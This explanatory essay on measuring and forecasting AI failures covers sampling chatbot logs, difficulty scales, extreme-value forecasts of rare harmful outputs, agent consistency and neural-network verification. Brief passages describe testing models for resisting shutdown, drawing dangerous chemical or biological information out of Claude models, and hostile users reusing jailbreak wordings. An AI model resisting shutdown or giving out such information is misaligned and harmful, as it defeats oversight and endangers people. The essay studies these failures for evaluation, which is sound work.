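Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports very different figures from a Forum AI study of four chatbots, three of them from companies whose products Gardner's researchers also tested. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In Gardner's figures, 5.1 per cent of answers to all questions had a clear factual error. The studies used different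 questions, products, dates and standards, so both could be right. An error rate depends on the questions and the standard used, so neither figure is the error rate of chatbots on elections in general.

### Sampling what users really ask

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, makes the strong claim that a general system has infinitely many edge cases, the unusual inputs on which a system is most likely to go wrong. If he is right, testers can never check them all.

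An image classifier, like a chatbot, has no finite list of edge cases. The researchers in the IDx-DR trial sampled patients, so unusual retinas could turn up about as often as they do in practice. A company that runs a chatbot can similarly log what users ask and sample from the log. If graders find no failures in 3,000 random conversations from last month's log, the failure rate for that month has the same upper bound of 0.1 per cent.

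Grading logged answers also tests the real product with its safeguards switched on. Users wrote the prompts for their own purposes, so the model has no artificial test to recognise, and most of the conversations will be new to it. Sampling from logs therefore restores a valid bound on average error, which is more than Yampolskiy's position would suggest. But outsiders need the company's help to do this, and users may object to strangers reading their conversations.

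Published incidents can't replace a log. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. Engineers can use such cases to classify the causes of failure, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar answers and reports were correct.

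Even a well-drawn sample represents only the uses in the log, just as a test on one hospital's X-rays represents only that hospital's mix of patients and scanners. But a chatbot's inputs can change faster than a hospital's, which usually change only when the hospital buys a scanner or admits different patients. Users can start using a chatbot for something new in an afternoon, and a successful use can spread quickly.

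Hostile users make past frequency an even less reliable guide to future risk. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a wording that makes a model explain how to commit a serious crime. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the wording can use it repeatedly and publish it, so its frequency last month is almost useless for predicting its frequency next month. Testers look for such wordings by attacking the system themselves, which can reveal weaknesses but can't show that none remain.

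Testing for rare harms also takes far more cases than people can grade. To show that severe failures occur in fewer than one conversation in a million, graders would have to check 3 million conversations and find none. At five minutes each, that is about 140 years of full-time work for one person. Even a specific, harmless-looking topic can be rare. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's estimate that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. A random sample would need about 3 million conversations to include 300 such requests. Software could search for them, but then the bound on the failure rate would cover only the requests it finds.

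Companies can use another language model as a grader, as 17 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did, but the grader's own errors then affect the result. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of bad answers and 5 per cent of good ones. If 2 per cent of the answers are bad, it will flag 6.5 per cent of all answers. A company that knows both of the grader's rates can calculate from this result that 2 per cent are bad. But if the grader actually flags 6 per cent of good answers, the same result implies that only about 0.7 per cent are bad. Experts must grade a large sample to estimate those rates precisely, so automatic grading reduces the human work but still requires some.

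For some answers, expert grading is not available either. A user who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise. Relins and Birks add that people disagree about which outputs are harmful, and that the same output can be harmful in one setting but not in another. If graders can't judge 20 per cent of the sampled answers and find errors in 1 per cent of the sample, the sample's failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 21 per cent. The company can publish a bound on the failure rate for the answers its graders could judge, but users may rely just as heavily on the answers they couldn't.

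## Can the failures of general-purpose models be forecast?

A company can calculate last month's failure rate from a log of conversations, but it would usually rather predict failures. It might want to forecast a model's average score on a test, whether the model will succeed at a particular task, or how often a rare kind of output will occur once millions of people use the model. An accurate forecast of the score may not help with the other two. If a model is sure to score 90 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions, it will get 100 of them wrong, but nobody can tell from the score which 100 they will be, or how often the model will do something that none of the questions provoked.

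### Difficulty and error

Average scores are the easiest to forecast, because they tend to rise when developers train larger models on more data with more computing power. For single tasks, the simplest forecast is that a model gets the easy ones right and fails only on hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 32 models from three families: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from an open scientific project. Developers had refined some of these models to follow instructions and left the others "raw".

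The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and make changes to texts such as a conference timetable. For each kind of task, the researchers looked for a measure that matched how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum. They used a survey to put these measures on one scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings.

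The share of correct answers fell as questions got harder, so difficulty predicted errors on average. But no model family had a general level of difficulty below which its models stopped making mistakes. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent correct. GPT-4 came closest to a safe region in science, where it was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty. It improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

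A user could therefore forecast that a model would make fewer mistakes on short sums than on long ones, but could not pick out sums that needed no checking. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will probably trust it to add 3,913 and 92, and may not notice when it gets that wrong. In a second study, they asked people to judge the models' outputs, and the participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. This was rare only for easy sums and for many of the scrambled words, where answers are easy to check.

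The researchers suggest that developers were aiming for higher benchmark scores, which a model can achieve by solving more hard problems while still missing some easy ones. Larger training collections may also contain more difficult material. The researchers did not test either explanation.

These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, both of which are now common. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These selected examples show that uneven failures persisted in 2024, but not how common they were. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2022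 that the mismatch might diminish over time.

### Guessing and declining

A model that makes unexpected mistakes is easier to use if it declines the questions it would get wrong. The 2024 study therefore sorted outputs into correct answers, wrong answers and "avoidant" outputs, such as refusals or text that didn't answer the question. Refined models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models were rarely much more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones, so users could infer little from a refusal about where the errors were.

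By late 2026, leading models differed widely in this respect. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures it with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model's guessing rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, when it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the rate at 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Other leading models guess far more often. In September, before it removed questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum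 effort.

The guessing rate does not measure how often a model is wrong. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and gets one wrong has a guessing rate of 100 per cent, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates in the comparison, at 8 per cent. The rate also does not show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly if it had tried.

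At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model must answer about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it fails to answer correctly. If we ignore partial answers, about 13 per cent of the answers it gives on this test are wrong. With the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 4 per cent, about 1 per cent of its answers would be wrong.

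Developers seem able to change the rate considerably. According to Artificial Analysis, the rate was 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points between two versions of Gemini. These falls suggest that better models need not guess more, despite the trend up to 2023.

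A user can treat a model's refusal to answer as a forecast that it would probably have failed. For some models, these forecasts are now quite dependable on factual questions. A low guessing rate on those questions is weaker evidence about how a model handles other requests. For example, a model asked to summarise a witness statement may leave out something important rather than decline.

### Rating what a task demands

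A model's benchmark score does little to predict whether it will answer the next question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that score would have to assume that the model was as likely to solve a very hard problem from the competition as an easy one. The score also poorly predicts how the model will do on other mathematics tests.

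Their alternative, called ADeLe, rates each question by the abilities it demands. It has 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, five areas of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. For example, a puzzle might ask where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it in Sally's absence. This may demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the questions by following written instructions for each scale. The researchers compared its ratings with people's and used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

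To forecast a model's failures, testers first run it on the rated questions and estimate the level it can handle on each scale. If there were only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. The comparison also explains why failure is expected. For better forecasts, the researchers train a small statistical program, called an "assessor", to estimate the probability of success from the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

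One of the scales, volume, covers tasks that are longer but not intellectually harder. If a model gets each of ten simple sums right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time. A tester who marks the ten sums as one task could wrongly conclude that the model is poor at arithmetic. Rating volume separately helps to prevent this.

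Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Its forecasts were better than those of assessors that worked from the question text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the assessors had not seen in training. This makes sense because a text-based assessor can learn the style of a familiar benchmark, much as the X-ray networks learned the marks of a hospital. A demand for arithmetic, however, means roughly the same thing in a new benchmark. ADeLe also works for people who can only send a model questions and read its answers, whereas probes need access to the model's activations.

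Beating text-based assessors is a modest achievement, because they typically do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Anyone who lets a model work unchecked on the tasks an assessor approves has to test the model and assessor together on a random sample, as they would test a classifier, and test them again if the source of the tasks changes.

ADeLe may also miss failures caused by wording. Two versions of a question that make the same demands get the same forecast, even if the model can answer only one of them. And the method requires questions with agreed answers, since testers can't otherwise estimate a model's abilities.

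The ability profiles help explain why models with similar averages fail on different tasks. In the model families the researchers studied, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Training a model to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, social understanding. A large model without such training might state an obscure legal rule correctly but misapply it, while a smaller reasoning model might be unable to state the rule but apply it correctly when given it.

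### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some outputs are so harmful that a developer wants to know whether they will occur even once in millions of conversations. If testers see none in 1,000 random conversations, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, which still allows up to 3,000 in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more by measuring how close each query comes to producing the harmful output.

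Because a language model's outputs are partly random, each query has some probability p of producing the behaviour. Testers can estimate p by repeating the query many times. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can also calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of that text. They can therefore learn something about a query's risk even if its first hundred answers were all harmless. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the researchers forecast how high p will get among many more queries than they tested.

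They first convert each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. Its chance of exceeding a value ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

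where μ sets the position of the distribution and β its spread. For high values of ψ, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. This leaves

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

which is a straight line. Now let ψ(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds, so that S = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

ψ(n) ≈ μ + β·ln n

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore adds the same amount to the score. Testers fit the line to the ten highest scores in their sample, extend it to the number of queries they expect in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

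Suppose a shop's chatbot must never promise a discount, and the shop tests it with 1,000 customer questions. One question in a hundred has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a promise, and one in a thousand has at least a 1 per cent chance. The last three rows of this table extend the line through those two points:

| Number of questions, n | Score ψ(n) | Probability that one question in n exceeds |
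|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

If the shop had asked each of the ten riskiest test questions only once, it would have had about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no promise. Yet the forecast is that the riskiest of a million questions would produce a promise about one time in four.

The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the value for one question in a thousand were 2 per cent instead of 1, the forecast for 100,000 questions would rise from 13 to 29 per cent. If it were 0.5 per cent, the forecast would fall to 4 per cent. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

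Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, to try to draw harmful information out of several Claude models. They also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was an undesirable action, such as resisting a shutdown, and combined them with about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields like sales and medicine. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the highest ones.

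The table gives the average size of the errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| What they forecast | Line through highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
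| Highest probability of an undesirable choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions leading to an undesirable choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, though the probabilities were often extremely small. The forecasts were better with larger samples. When the researchers used only 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their harmful-information forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34 per cent of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72 per cent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

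Most of these tests used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, but a model can express the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of drawing out the information, but at least one query in the larger set did. The forecasts correctly predicted this in about three-quarters of these cases.

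A developer also has to consider queries that each carry little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found cases in their data where the combined risk was high although no single query was very risky.

The main assumption is that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. The researchers did not examine what happens when users change their behaviour, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest tests covered sets about a thousand times the size of the sample, while popular models receive billions of queries. They consider further extrapolation reasonable because it extends the same line, but the trend could stop being linear where nobody has data.

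The forecast could also miss a separate group of queries. Suppose one customer in 50,000 uses a phrase that always makes a shop's chatbot promise a discount. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 98 per cent chance of not including the phrase, and the scores of the other questions would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues justify their choice of the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, and partly by its success in their tests. Neither guarantees that a new model's riskiest queries will follow that pattern.

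The method can therefore help developers decide where to look for failures and when to delay a release, but it does not produce a certificate. A confidence bound from a random sample is weaker for rare events, but it holds for any distribution of risks among the queries. A developer could use both and update the forecast with new queries as people start using the model.

### Success on one run and failure on the next

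Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents had become more predictable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used 26 of its 50 original tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

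They ran every task five times with the same instructions. Where they could, they also switched off the random choice of text fragments, but small differences remained, for instance because a busy server rounds numbers slightly differently. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, they calculate consistency as

(2p − 1)²

and then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task or always fails at it scores 1. With four successes in five runs it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04.

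Consistency stayed low even in the newest models, and agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with measures of robustness to changes such as rewording and of how well an agent judges its own success. This combined score rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years but hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' results vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

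Part of this pattern may come from the formula for consistency. An agent that never solves a task scores a perfect 1, while a successor that solves it in four runs out of five scores 0.36, although any user would prefer the successor. Agents can therefore become more useful without improving on this measure. Low consistency is still an obstacle to forecasting, because one successful run is then weak evidence about the next.

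Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents after each task to estimate the chance that they had succeeded. These estimates can be right on average without identifying the failures. If an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks and always states 80 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate. But its estimates don't help a manager who can check only a fifth of its work decide which fifth to check. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had worsened in some of the newest models.

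The τ-bench errors show that a wrong answer key can make an accurate forecast look inaccurate. When an agent was confident and correct but the key was wrong, the original benchmark counted the agent as overconfident. Almost all agents therefore looked more predictable on the 26 checked tasks. The rankings of individual models are less certain than the overall pattern, because 26 tasks is a small sample and the researchers tried only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark.

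A similar problem appears outside customer service and web browsing. *Beyond accuracy* reports on twelve models that researchers ran three times each as tools for medical assessment. Several models made no errors when they completed the job but failed entirely on at least one run. The paper also cites a separate comparison in which a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs in 83 per cent of cases. Even a forecast of an average score is therefore uncertain if it rests on one run.

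### Systematic and erratic errors

How far a failure can be forecast depends on whether the model repeats it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts, using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time has no bias and a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

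Researchers measured how erratic the errors were in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all of them, errors were more erratic when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made less erratic errors on easy tasks, but their errors on hard tasks were as erratic as those of smaller models, or more so. The researchers conclude that making models larger will probably not eliminate erratic errors.

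When a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question, its errors were much more erratic. But when the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, the errors became slightly more consistent, so the first result does not show that longer reasoning causes erratic errors. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model is struggling. Testers could use it as a warning if they check how often it is right on the tasks they care about.

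Once testers discover a systematic error, they can forecast when it will recur. If a model always misreads a certain date format, its users can avoid that format or correct the results. When errors are erratic, nobody can forecast which attempt will fail, but repeating the task can reveal the problem. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70 per cent of attempts, independently each time, the majority answer from five attempts will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Repetition is impractical for many agents, though, because each attempt can have real effects, such as issuing a refund.

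Hägele and colleagues argue that future accidents may look more like industrial mishaps than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with clear right answers, which the formula needs. It is weaker for open-ended goals, where the bias is hard to calculate, and it doesn't rule out systematic failures caused by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training.

Different models can make the same errors, as separately written programs do, so comparing their answers can miss systematic errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. A clinic that treated agreement between the models as a sign of correctness would have accepted those answers. The errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned changing scientific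 knowledge, which could help testers forecast which new questions would be risky.

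## What can be proved about a network's behaviour?

Forecasts and test results always leave some chance of an unexpected failure. Formal verification can remove that chance for a defined set of inputs by proving that the network meets its specification on every one of them.

### Collision avoidance with 300 units

The ACAS Xu system advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers first stored its advice in a very large table, then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and calculates a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

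*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that these networks should have and introduces a program to check them. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score whenever an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property defines "close" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet and sets ranges for the other inputs too. These ranges contain far too many encounters to test one by one.

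The proof relies on the simplicity of ReLU units. If a unit's inputs add up to a negative number, the unit is "off" and outputs zero. Otherwise, it is "on" and outputs the sum. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly check whether any encounter breaks the property. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

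Katz and colleagues avoided most of this work by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when they had to. Many units stay on or off throughout the chosen set of encounters, and many patterns can't occur at all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

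### Why some proofs take so long

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Running the network on an input that violates a property quickly confirms the violation. But finding such an input, or showing that none exists, is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

One of these puzzles, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". It can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The example condition fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the unit

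ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. A second output prevents cheating with fractions. It adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly too.

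NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100 cases.

### Bounds on a network with two units

Most modern tools start by calculating limits on what each unit can output. Suppose the fruit packer uses a tiny network to measure how much a peach's redness x₁ and softness x₂ disagree:

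h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The packer wants a proof that y stays below 0.3 whenever both cues lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method allows both units to output 0.2 at once.

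Splitting solves the problem. If the first unit is on, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so the second unit outputs zero and y is at most 0.2. If the first unit is off, only the second unit can contribute to y, and y is again at most 0.2. These two cases cover every peach in the range.

A cleverer bound avoids the split. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing each unit with its line gives

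y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The cues cancel, which leaves a bound of 0.2. Unlike the ranges, the lines show that the two units depend on the same cues.

In larger networks, these bounds can become looser from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that severe over-approximation can make such methods fail to prove properties that are true, though they work well in practice. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a tool that puts most effort into the first layers, uses faster and coarser bounds for the deeper ones, and passes inconclusive results to an exact solver. A bound that is too loose to prove a property does not disprove it, so the packer could not conclude from 0.4 that any peach breaks the rule.

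### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

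The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In 2026 it solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91 per cent. These are some of its results:

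| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

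The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now have a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all 186.

The difficulty of formally verifying a network depends on its type and on the set of inputs the proof has to cover, as well as on its size. Levy and Perl write that verification becomes intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, but the VGG-16 result shows that this is too pessimistic as a general rule. The transformers are harder to verify than VGG-16 despite being about 2,000 times smaller, partly because their attention heads multiply changing quantities together. The tool solved 20 of 21 problems about image-generating networks that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

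The 94 per cent is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on a new network. The α,β-CROWN team supplied three of the image benchmarks and removed photographs that a simple method could verify, which made the problems harder. They also excluded most photographs with known attacks from the transformer benchmark.

Verifiers can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition doesn't yet require evidence for a verdict of "proved". A tool called ACT returned that verdict for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks because nobody had a counterexample. Those verdicts may be correct, but ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check. They also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers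 round their results. A network that barely meets a property in exact arithmetic could therefore violate it when it runs.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so "an intruder straight ahead" can be written as a range of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Nobody can write down a rule for which of these lists show a pedestrian, and such a rule could largely replace a neural network built to find pedestrians.

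Most proofs about image classifiers therefore show that the network's label for a particular photograph, whose correct label is known, stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than some small ε. In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. In another benchmark, the camera can move, but in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples within the stated range, but it doesn't cover larger changes to the scene, such as a pedestrian opening an umbrella.

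A proof that the label is stable doesn't show that it is correct. The two transformers in the competition classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly.

Testers can get a more useful figure by combining proofs with a random sample. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test photographs in ten categories. For 66 per cent, its developers could also prove that it would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. If the photographs are a random sample, the same guarantee should hold for about 66 per cent of new photographs from the same source, give or take one percentage point. The network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57 per cent correctly, and could be proved to stay correct under such changes for only 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify about 95 per cent of such photographs correctly,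 so networks trained for provable stability are currently a good deal less accurate.

Another approach describes the inputs with a second network. In one benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark's designers attached an image generator whose inputs include the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle, which let them write properties in terms of position and angle. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. They cover what the camera will see only to the extent that the generator is realistic, which somebody has to test on real images.

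### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about small changes to an input without examining the network's parameters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most common category. It draws the noise for each pixel value independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

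Suppose the winning category receives a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. An attacker who shifts the original image by a distance d also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the winning share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. This share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than

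R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Therefore, no attack within distance R can change the reported category. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit from its sample. If 3,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three gives p ≥ 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.1. Multiplying this by σ = 0.25 gives a certified distance of about 0.77. Within that distance, an attacker could change one pixel value by about three-quarters of the range from black to white, or all 150,528 values by only 0.002 each, which is about half a brightness step.

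The method works on networks of any size or design, and it requires only that the noise is truly random and has the stated shape. But the guarantee covers only the system that votes over noisy copies, so a company that tests with noise and then deploys the original network has no certificate for it. More noise increases σ but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images.

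### RoMA and the bell curve

Smoothing protects against the worst change within a certain distance. RoMA, the method that Levy and Perl propose for regulators, instead estimates how often a random change would cause an error. The testers choose an input that the network classifies correctly, make many randomly altered copies and run the network on each. From each output they record the highest confidence given to any wrong category. They then check whether these values follow a bell curve, using a statistical test called Anderson-Darling. If they don't, the testers try to rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation. If the values now fit, with mean m and standard deviation s, the estimated probability that a wrong category's confidence exceeds a threshold t is

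1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

with t on the same scale as the values.

Suppose 1,000 altered images give a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the formula gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Without assuming a bell curve, 1,000 cases with no failure support an upper bound of only 0.3 per cent. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any value the testers observed.

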